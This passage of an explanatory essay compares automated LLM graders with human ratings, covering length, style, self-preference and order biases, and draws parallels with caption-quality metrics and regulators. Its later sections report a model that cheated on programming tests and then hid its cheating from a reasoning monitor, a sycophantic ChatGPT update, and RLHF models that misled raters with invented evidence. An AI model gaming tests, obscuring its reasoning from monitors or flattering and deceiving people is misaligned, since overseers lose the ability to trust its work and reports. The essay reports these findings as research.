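When a grader listened to the recordings, its scores for the non-verbal cues barely correlated with the listeners' scores. When it read a transcript with notes such as "laughs", the correlation was often above 0.85. The notes helped because the grader no longer had to recognise the sounds itself, which was the difficult part. A grader that reads transcripts can judge whether laughter was appropriate, but it can't tell whether the notes are right.

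Du and colleagues also found that graders agreed with people more often when they used a rubric than when they made a pairwise choice. In the published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking of the 11 systems has a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human ranking from rubrics, but only 0.45 with the one from pairwise choices. Clearer criteria probably explain part of the difference. Pairwise rankings are also noisier, for both people and graders, because each pairwise choice gives only one verdict, while a rubric assessment gives seven to nine.

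### How unreliable verdicts can give a reliable ranking

Like a caption metric, a grader can rank whole systems correctly while being wrong about many single outputs. Suppose people prefer assistant A's answer to B's on 60% of questions. A grader agrees with people 70% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. It will then choose A on

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

of questions. The grader's errors have reduced A's lead, but A is still ahead. With 100 questions, the grader will put A first about 79% of the time. With 1,000 questions, it will do so more than 99% of the time, even though it is still wrong about 30% of the answers.

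The calculation depends on the errors being evenly spread. Suppose instead that the grader is biased toward some feature of B's style, so it disagrees with people on 45% of the questions where they prefer A but on only 7.5% of those where they prefer B. Its overall agreement is still 70%, but it chooses A only 36% of the time. It therefore wrongly ranks B above A, and adding more questions would only make that ranking look more certain.

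Real studies show the same contrast between rankings and single verdicts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three automated graders and three people assessed legal reasoning about human rights cases, produced under three settings. All six ranked the settings in the same order. On individual answers, each grader's scores correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33. The agreement on the order is less impressive than it sounds, because three settings have only six possible orders.

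The paper concludes that the graders followed their own pattern rather than human judgement, because they agreed with each other much more (α = 0.41) than the people did (α = 0.09). Noise in the human scores is another possible explanation. If 0.09 is the reliability of one person's scores, even a perfect grader would correlate with the average of three people's scores at only about 0.48, and a fourth person would at about 0.14. The true maximum may be higher than 0.48, because alpha also falls when some raters are stricter than others. Still, these results can't show that the graders were worse than another human rater.

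In a larger example, Hisada and colleagues changed the rubric but kept the same grader. They scored 18 assistants with a machine-translated version of HealthBench and with the version that physicians had adapted for Japan. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.817, meaning that about 91% of the 153 pairs of assistants were in the same order. But where the wording of a criterion had changed, 17.7% of the verdicts on identical answers changed. Regrading with identical criteria changed 7.3% of verdicts, so most of the changes came from the rubric.

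For a conversation about chest pain, the translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers, which none of the 54 answers gave. Under the adapted rubric, 48 of them met the requirement by giving Japan's number, 119. Every assistant had lost the same 9 points because of the mistake, so it had little effect on the ranking. But it would have misled a hospital that wanted to know whether a particular assistant gives correct emergency advice.

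### Users, paid annotators and experts

Human raters differ in what they know and in what researchers ask of them. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users who write their own questions. They know what they wanted, and their votes directly measure what they liked. But only one person votes on each conversation, so the votes can't show how often two users would agree. Users may also be unable to tell whether an answer is true, especially if they asked because they didn't know.

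Paid annotators can judge the same answer several times, so researchers can measure their agreement. But annotators have less reason to care about the answer, and they often know little about the subject. The *HumanAgencyBench* researchers looked at cases where the annotators and the grader disagreed, and they tended to side with the grader. They suggest that the annotators may have lacked knowledge or spent too little time on each reply. However, the researchers had written the grader's instructions, so they may have been inclined to agree with it.

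Automated graders may agree less with experts, who can judge whether advice is correct, than with non-experts. Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model they compared correlated more strongly with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. They speculate that non-experts and language models both respond to surface features such as fluency, while experts apply stricter standards. But the two groups rated different collections of texts, so the experts' tasks may have been harder.

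Experts don't provide a single correct standard either. The physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study disagreed on about a quarter of the criteria, though each needed only a yes or a no. For *BriefMe* (2025), a test of writing legal briefs, one of the paper's authors with relevant training rated the fairness of scores given by legal experts and a grader, from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fully fair). For summaries of legal arguments, the grader's scores received an average fairness rating of 4.6, while the averages for individual experts ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. One reviewer's opinion is weak evidence that the grader was better than the experts, but the range among the experts suggests that a grader's measured agreement could depend heavily on which experts a developer hires.

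## Do automated graders favour some assistants for reasons people do not share?

Some automated graders do, although recent ones are less biased in several ways than those of 2023 and 2024. Answer order now has little effect on many recent graders, and padding an answer can lower its score. But graders tested in 2025 rewarded flattery more than people did, and some models score their own answers a few points higher than other graders do. Graders also prefer long, well-formatted answers. People share part of that preference, and the shared part does not make a grader worse at predicting perceived quality.

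A bias distorts a ranking when it helps one assistant more than another, just as WER favoured ASR captions over broadcast captions that viewers rated about the same. Suppose a grader adds g points for every 100 words in an answer, while people add p. If assistants A and B write x_A and x_B hundred words on average, the grader's comparison is off by

bias towards A = (g − p) × (x_A − x_B)

If g is 0.3, p is 0.1 and A's answers are 200 words longer, A gains 0.4 points that people would not give it. The bias disappears if length raises people's ratings as much as it raises the grader's, or if both assistants' answers are equally long. In *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of graders that listen to spoken answers, every grader preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated equal. This had little effect on the rankings of assistants, because such ties made up only about 20% of the data and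 the preference did not favour particular assistants.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and warned that style could outweigh factual errors. A grader that shares this weakness with people may predict their ratings well and still reward wrong answers.

### Length

Longer answers are often more complete, so a model that learns from human preferences may learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. In the AlpacaEval test, GPT-4 Turbo compares an assistant's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of baseline answers, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote when prompted normally. For *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same assistants to answer concisely, normally or in as much detail as possible. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its win rate against its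 own normal answers from 50% to 64.3%.

Their correction estimates how often the assistant would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. It first fits a regression to the grader's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(a + b · tanh(ΔL / s) + c · d)

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The term a is the assistant's general advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, extra words matter less as the difference in length grows. The last term allows for d, the difficulty of each instruction. The second step sets ΔL to zero, recalculates the probability for every instruction and averages the results.

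Suppose a is −0.4, b is 0.8, and the assistant's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring difficulty, the assistant's predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76), or 55%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so its lead comes from length.

The correction made win rates depend less on the request for short or long answers:

| Assistant | Original: concise | Original: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: detailed |
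|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

For Claude 2.1, the gap narrowed only from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since asking for detail can also improve the content. Across 38 assistants, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value for this improvement was 0.07.

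The corrected score can still be manipulated. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. Dubois and colleagues also cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate for this set was 3.7%, but the correction treated the losses as an effect of short length and raised it to 25.9%. Limiting the size of b reduced this to 12.2%.

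#### Do people prefer longer answers too?

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected grades for 5,364 answers from nine models. Three trained people rated each answer, and the same nine models graded the answers as well. The models gave longer answers higher scores, but this association almost disappeared once the regression included the human ratings. People had evidently valued the longer answers in much the same way.

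The result is different when the extra words add nothing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to make answers wordier and then to undo the change. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting was present in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged them, and length was one of the two features on which these models differed most from people.

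Tests of newer graders differ on the direction of the bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave graders the same comparison twice unchanged and once with a change that should not affect the verdict. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with the alteration. When they padded the better answer, all five graders from 2026 changed their verdicts against it in more than 5% of cases beyond chance, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured padding.

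Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every grader). By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its graders favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Its pairs included answers with added filler and answers with content removed. Claude and GPT-4o penalised filler but still favoured the more complete answer, a distinction that a correlation with length cannot show.

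Neither Lukassen and colleagues nor Norman and colleagues measured people's preference for length on the same pairs. A grader that ignores or penalises length might therefore still differ from people, by favouring length less than they do.

### Formatting and tone

Chatbot Arena's operators have measured how style affects human votes. The site ranks assistants with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a version that adds four features of style:

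P(A wins) = logistic(β_A − β_B + Σ γₖzₖ)

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two assistants. Each zₖ measures the difference between the two answers on one feature, and γₖ shows how much voters respond to it. The difference is relative to the two answers' total, so 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 500 counts for much less than 40 against 20. The ranking with style control uses only the strengths, as if every pair of answers had the same style.

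The coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between otherwise equal assistants, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the votes, while an answer with one standard deviation more list formatting would win about 51%. Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

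This adjustment changes the results of human votes, so it makes the ranking a worse measure of what voters liked. A grader that matched the original votes perfectly would need to share the voters' taste for length. Style control also cannot separate length from the useful content that often comes with it. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer both longer and better.

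The first version left out tone. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added it, using a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but the number of emojis had almost no effect. These results are still observational, so the very positive answers may also have been better in other ways.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs isolate such features more directly. Alongside the three graders, they tested four reward models, which give each answer a single score for use in training. Together these models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. The reward models largely agreed with people here, differing from the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs.

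About 75% to 85% of the time, the automated graders chose the answer that praised the user or agreed excessively. People chose it about 50% of the time. The graders also favoured vague answers that made many broad claims. An assistant that writes this way would have an advantage with these graders that it would not have with these human raters.

An answer can also sound authoritative by citing sources. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to answers and found that recent graders often judged an answer worse once it contained one, whereas earlier work had found the opposite. Some of the citations were implausible, so the graders may have been right to penalise them. Nobody tested how people would react to the same citations.

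Emotional tone remains a problem. Lukassen and colleagues tested answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the rewrites swayed the 2026 graders at least as much as they swayed older graders. GPT-4 Turbo wrote these versions and may also have made the explanations less clear. Without human judgements of the same texts, it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from tone. Arena voters like positive answers, but this does not settle the question, because the rewritten texts answered mathematics and science questions and most of the tones were unpleasant.

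### A model's preference for its own answers

An automated grader might prefer its own answers because it recognises its own writing, or because it favours any text it finds predictable, which would include its own. Its answers might also be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a high win rate for the grader's own answers does not show whether they won through bias or quality.

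Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated the two by using human ratings as a measure of quality. In simplified form, their regression is

grader's score = a + b × human score + c × own + f × family

where "own" is 1 if the grader wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" does the same for related models from the same company. The coefficient c is therefore the bonus a grader gives itself over an equally rated answer from an unrelated model.

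GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored their own answers higher than people's ratings would predict, and GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. The excess was up to about 0.02, on a scale where most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. That is small, but so was the difference between leading assistants. Noise in the human ratings may exaggerate the excess, because the regression then fails to account fully for a strong model's better answers. The results were similar when scores from unrelated graders replaced the human ratings.

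#### Rubrics and newer models

Rubrics reduce the problem but do not remove it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade one another's work. For programming tasks, each criterion was whether the code passed a particular test, so running the code gave the right verdict. When the code had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely. GPT-5's mistakes were rare, however, as 97% of its verdicts were correct.

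The effect on scores is easier to judge from the health conversations in HealthBench. After adjusting for each grader's general strictness, Pombal and colleagues found these bonuses on a 100-point scale:

| Grader | Bonus for its own answers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.9 |
| GPT-5 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.2 |

Four or five points could change the order of leading assistants. But the comparison was with the majority verdict of five graders, so the table does not show whether physicians would have agreed with GPT-5.

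Other recent studies find weak or inconsistent effects. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for quality and each grader's severity. Telling a grader that a text was its own or another model's did change its scores, which is a good reason to hide the assistants' names. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites a test of 20 graders on pairs of equal quality. Eight graders favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

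#### A taste that models share

Graders may also have a common preference for text written by language models in general. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. The researchers counted a preference as bias only if it was stronger than that of human judges. Żatuchin reanalysed the published results for five models, each of which had served as both writer and judge. For consumer products, the gap between models and people was very large:

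| Writer of the model's description | Models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% to 95% of the time | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% to 76% of the time | 29% |

Żatuchin then allowed for differences between writers and between judges. Across products, research papers and films, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The shared preference was far larger than any preference for a model's own writing. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.

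This shared preference is the closest counterpart to WER's bias towards ASR captions. It may matter little when a grader compares two assistants, since models wrote all the answers. But a grader comparing a human adviser with an assistant could favour the assistant even if people preferred the human.

### The order of the answers

The order in which two texts are shown seems to act mainly as a tie-breaker. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), automated graders chose which of two texts would be easier for students, and teachers' judgements served as the correct ranking. Swapping the texts changed the graders' verdicts mostly when the two were close in difficulty, so the usual measures of order bias exaggerated the damage to the overall ranking.

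Many newer graders are also less sensitive to order. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, swapping the answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond chance and 21% of GPT-4o's, but at most 6% for the 2026 graders. Norman and colleagues still found large differences between models. The first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 points with the small model Qwen 3 8B. The last two gave very consistent verdicts when they repeated a comparison, so repeating it in the same order would not have revealed the problem.

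The effect of order also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from neutral in Norman and colleagues' test with chat answers. When it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with the order in 908 cases, and in 794 of them it chose the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases.

Order bias has also returned in typed decision models, a new kind of grader. These are mostly language models retrained to return a probability for each option without writing an explanation. Lukassen and colleagues found order bias in all eight they tested, even with instructions to ignore order. These graders cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, so developers may be tempted to use them widely.

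The standard correction is the double comparison described earlier, in which a changed verdict counts as a tie or as half a win for each side. A decision model's two probabilities can be averaged. Each assistant then appears equally often in each position, so a fixed preference for one position cannot favour either assistant.

Swapping the order of the texts can hide a grader's preference, because it does not reveal which text the grader would have chosen on content when position decided the result. In one of Żatuchin's examples, position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's comparisons involving its own product descriptions, but only 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. Where content decided, Llama chose its own text 83% of the time. Over all comparisons the figure was only 63%, because undecided pairs counted as half a win for each side. Across the four sets of comparisons Żatuchin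 could check, however, the order effect was about equal between sources on average.

These studies do not report how often people change their choice when the order of the answers changes. Random ordering prevents any such effect from favouring one assistant in human votes, but the effect would still make the votes noisier.

### Panels of different graders

If each grader favours its own company's models, a panel of graders from several companies should partly cancel these preferences. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five graders from different families on instructions that software could check. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, but some remained.

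A panel works best if its members make different mistakes. When their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent graders that k graders are worth is

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten graders had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206)). The nine graders in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to only 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

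Graders built on models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that shared errors persisted across model families and styles of instruction. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of several graders did not clearly beat the best single grader on any of seven datasets. Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used one small model as a jury of five, which raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

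A panel also leaves in place any preference its members share, such as a taste for model-written text.

### Where the parallel with captions holds and fails

Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, which tests whether a grader favours its own answers, could also test whether WER favours ASR captions. A researcher would replace the grader's score with WER and "own answer" with "ASR caption". The coefficient would then measure how much lower WER is for an ASR caption than for a broadcast caption with the same viewer rating. In Thompson and colleagues' data, this difference would be large.

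The causes are different, however. WER does not measure delay or speaker labels, so adding a separate measure of delay fills a gap. A grader can detect lists, flattery and cautious wording in an answer, but it may give them more or less weight than people do. The developer has to find out how much weight the grader gives them, and instructions alone may not change it.

A grader's preferences can also change with the next model, whereas the formula for WER stays the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the 2026 graders penalised it. A length correction fitted to GPT-3.5 Turbo would therefore penalise long answers that the 2026 graders had already marked down.

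## What happens when the score becomes a target?

A score that predicts people's opinions fairly well may stop doing so once somebody tries to raise it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. Canada made a form of WER compulsory for live captions and later replaced it, partly because broadcasters could not reach the target. The problem is more severe for developers of AI assistants, because training can optimize for high scores much more intensively than any captioner does.

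### Canada's 95% rule

Canada's broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), set its first compulsory standards for English captions in 2012. Broadcasters wanted to test the standards in real conditions first, but the CRTC pointed out that the industry had already had more than four years. Live captions had to average at least 95% word-for-word accuracy over each programme, a maximum WER of 5%. The American broadcast captions that Thompson and colleagues tested averaged a WER of 33.8%, and even those for news averaged 15.2%.

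In October 2014, broadcasters told the CRTC that they could not meet the standard. By their own account, every English-language broadcaster was breaking its licence conditions. When the CRTC asked for comments, nobody defended the rule as effective or achievable. The CRTC (2016) concluded that it was measurable but "neither sufficiently effective nor achievable", and suspended it while a working group of broadcasters, captioning companies and disability organisations tried out NER. The CRTC still expected, but did not require, broadcasters to work towards 95%. CAD-ASC, the Canadian Association of the Deaf, also calls the old method "ineffective and unworkable".

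The working group described how trying to caption every word can make captions worse. A captioner who tries to keep up with fast speech falls behind and eventually drops a long passage to catch up. WER counts the dropped words but not the delay.

NER also had problems. The first evaluators in the Canadian trial had only three hours of training, and their scores were inconsistent. Their scores became more consistent after Pablo Romero-Fresco, who developed NER, trained and certified them. The CRTC (2019) then adopted a minimum score of 98, compulsory from March 2020, but still considered word-for-word accuracy the ideal. One captioning company thought 98 was too lenient and proposed 99, but the CRTC kept 98 because other countries used it. Nobody had yet compared NER scores with viewers' ratings of programmes, and Canada's previous target was also untested.

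Broadcasters also choose which programmes to score. Each must score two a month, normally one news programme and one from a genre that fairly represents its live output. The Captioning Group, another captioning company, warned that broadcasters could pick their "best" programmes and proposed choosing at random. The regulator left the choice with broadcasters because nobody had reported any problems with it.

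The American clips show how much such a choice could matter. Only 11 of the 70 broadcast clips reached an NER score of 98, so a clip chosen at random would pass 16% of the time, and the best of five random clips would pass about 59% of the time. A broadcaster could therefore greatly improve its reported results without improving any captions, though there is no evidence that Canadian broadcasters have done this.

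### Measurement without a target in Britain

Ofcom, the British regulator, decided to publish measurements without setting targets. Ofcom's *The quality of live subtitling* (2013) proposed separate figures for speed, delay and accuracy, because a single combined score "might conceal more than it would reveal". Publication would let broadcasters compare themselves with one another and let viewers see whether quality was improving.

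Every six months for two years, Ofcom selected samples of news, entertainment and chat shows, so broadcasters could not submit their best work. The broadcasters scored the samples with NER, and researchers from the University of Roehampton checked the results. The BBC and Sky opposed a target for delay, arguing that it might harm other aspects of quality. Their concern was reasonable, because a captioner can nearly always save time by checking less.

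The exercise covered 78,000 captions, with an average NER score of 98.4, as Romero-Fresco and Fresno report. The average delay, however, exceeded Ofcom's recommended maximum of 3 seconds. It was 5.6 seconds in the first report, according to *Ofcom study reveals average 5.6 second delay in live subtitles* (2014), an article on the British deaf news site The Limping Chicken, and still 5.6 seconds in the last, according to the site's *Ofcom publishes fourth report into live subtitles, saying delay is too long* (2015). Publishing the figures evidently did not reduce the average delay, although each report covered different programmes and nobody knows what would have happened without the reports.

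Ofcom's *Ensuring the quality of TV and on-demand services* (2024) replaced the 3-second maximum delay for subtitles with a recommended average of 4.5 seconds. Ofcom argued that the figure had to be achievable to encourage improvement. The National Association of Deafened People wanted to keep 3 seconds. An average also allows some subtitles to be very late if others are prompt enough to compensate. If half the subtitles are one second late and half are eight seconds late, the average is 4.5 seconds.

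Romero-Fresco's research group proposed a minimum NER score of 98. Ofcom instead planned to discuss numerical measures with a working group. Ofcom judges quality case by case, considering accuracy, timing, readability, presentation style and descriptions of sounds.

Britain sets numerical targets for how much television is subtitled. The required share of subtitled programmes on many channels rose from 10% in 2005 to 80% within a decade. To reach these quotas, broadcasters had to subtitle more live programmes, which are the hardest to subtitle well, and complaints about quality continued. The 2024 rules make explicit that subtitles count towards a quota only if they are good enough.

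### The United States and the new rules for streaming

The FCC's caption quality rules in the United States cover accuracy, synchronicity, completeness and placement, but include no method for measuring any of them. According to Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, no metric has been widely adopted because viewers, captioning companies, programme makers and broadcasters disagree about what matters. The FCC considered WWER in one proceeding, but neither consumers nor the industry supported it. More recently, there has been a proposal to adopt NER.

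Canada and Britain both addressed captioning on streaming services in 2026, and neither chose an accuracy score for live programmes. In Canada, the CRTC (2026) requires new pre-recorded programmes on streaming services to have completely accurate captions with suitable placement and timing. For live programmes, it found no consensus on how to measure accuracy and too little evidence to justify a target. It will rely on complaints and annual reports for now. Canadian television broadcasters must still reach an NER score of 98 in English and 85% accuracy in French.

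The draft code that Ofcom (2026) published in May would gradually raise the required share of subtitled programmes on large streaming services from 20% to 80%. Quality would again be judged case by case.

### A number in place of viewers' needs

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people or institutions adopt a simplified version of their values, usually a number, and let it guide their decisions. Someone may buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about steps. A captioning company could likewise start by wanting viewers to follow the programme and end up wanting a score of 98.

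Caption researchers have a similar worry. Thompson and colleagues question the value of a metric that doesn't improve things for viewers, and stress that DHH people's needs differ widely. One viewer may read slowly and want fewer words, while another needs every word on time to make sense of what they can partly hear. A single target imposes the same compromise on both. The BBC and Sky wanted research into the best balance between accuracy, delay and other qualities, but Ofcom declined in 2013, partly because the answer would not be "valid for all subtitle users, nor fixed for all time".

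But it is hard to hold anyone to account without a number. American broadcasters say that ASR captions are as accurate as human ones, while viewers complain about them, and a rule that requires accuracy but sets no number cannot settle the dispute. When Canada considered suspending its 95% rule, the Public Interest Advocacy Centre objected that viewers needed a measurable standard in the meantime. In Britain, the deaf charity RNID wanted companies to share the results of their quality checks for the same reason. The BBC had argued in 2013 that compulsory accuracy reports might add little, because broadcasters had already agreed quality checks with their subtitling companies. Ofcom replied that viewers and other broadcasters could not see the details of those checks.

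Regulators can partly address both concerns by publishing several measures and choosing the samples themselves, as Ofcom did. This makes it harder to hide late captions behind a good accuracy score, but it doesn't ensure faster captions. The delay stayed at 5.6 seconds.

### Training against an imperfect score

Developers often train AI assistants to write answers that score highly on a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines what happens when this training goes too far.

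The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because constantly asking people for new ratings would have been too expensive. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's judgements, then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

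They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The formulas they fitted to the gold score, measured as the gain over the original model, are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at the start, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. For best-of-n, d² is log n − (n − 1)/n.

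Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gold score then peaks at d = α/2β = 1.25, which corresponds to choosing the answer with the highest proxy score out of about 12. At d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, the gain is back to zero. The chosen answer is then no better on average than one picked at random, even though the top proxy score has kept rising.

In the experiments, larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that model. The models were small by today's standards, and the gold model was only a substitute for people, but it let the researchers measure the "true" score as often as they liked.

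Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they studied methods that train an assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Quality often began to decline before the first pass through the data was complete.

A score can also lose its value as a warning. For *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat on the tests that checked its code. A second model could often detect this by reading the first one's written reasoning, where it openly stated its plan to cheat. The researchers then added the second model's verdict to the reward. With enough training, the first model still cheated but no longer mentioned it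 in its reasoning, so the second model missed most cheating of the kind it had been good at catching.

### When human approval is the target

Using people's own reactions instead of a model's predictions may not be safer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

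OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the changes were released together, the episode does not show how much of the effect came from the button-based reward.

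The new version scored well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor check on a model trained to be liked, because if flattery raises the reward, it will probably raise the trial results too.

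Raters can also be wrong about facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied training with human feedback on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared these decisions with the known solutions.

Training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs. The trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and more of them passed the simple tests that people wrote. Nobody had instructed the model to deceive, but answers that looked right earned a higher reward whether or not they were correct.

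With more time, the raters might have caught more of the mistakes. But developers also have to limit the time they pay raters for, and ordinary users may spend only seconds on an answer. Perceived quality improved in this experiment, so a grader that matched the raters perfectly would have reported an improvement.

### Tuning for a leaderboard

Companies can treat Chatbot Arena's public ranking as a target. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second. Meta had optimised this version for conversation, and developers could not download it. The downloadable version later entered the ranking in 32nd place. LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preference.

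The votes for the experimental version were genuine, so the site's users probably did prefer it. The mistake was treating its ranking as evidence about a different model.

A company can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed parts of the paper's analysis, but this effect follows from picking the highest of several noisy scores.

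### Why a good correlation may not last

Optimising an imperfect score can still improve quality, though by less than the score suggests. Suppose a grader's scores correlate with people's ratings at 0.69, and both follow a normal distribution. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers, its expected score is 2.5 standard deviations above average, and its expected rating from people is about 1.7 standard deviations above average.

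The danger comes from rare answers that the grader badly misjudges. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the highest score but that people dislike. A developer who checks the grader on 200 random answers has an 82% chance of seeing no such answer, so the trick will usually have no effect on the measured correlation. If the developer then uses the grader to choose the best of 10 answers, it will pick one with the trick about 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers, it will do so 63% of the time. Training on the grader's scores can also make the trick more common, because it rewards the assistant for using it.

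Goodhart's law may also apply to speech recognition, whose developers have spent decades trying to lower WER. As the law would suggest, WER predicted viewers' ratings less well for ASR captions than for broadcast captions. But NER also did worse on ASR captions, and developers of speech recognisers rarely optimise for it, so Goodhart's law is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For broadcast captions, the correlation between WER and ratings was −0.69, in a country where no regulator had set a target score. If the FCC made WER a target, captioners would change how they work, and the correlation could weaken.

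## How should an automatic score be tested against human ratings?

The most useful test compares the automatic score with ratings from the people it stands in for, using outputs like those it will be applied to. The comparison is made separately for each captioning method or assistant. A few hundred human ratings can reveal a large bias, but they can rarely separate two systems of similar quality. Evaluators can also use the same ratings to correct the automatic score, rather than accept it as it is or discard it.

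### Planning the test

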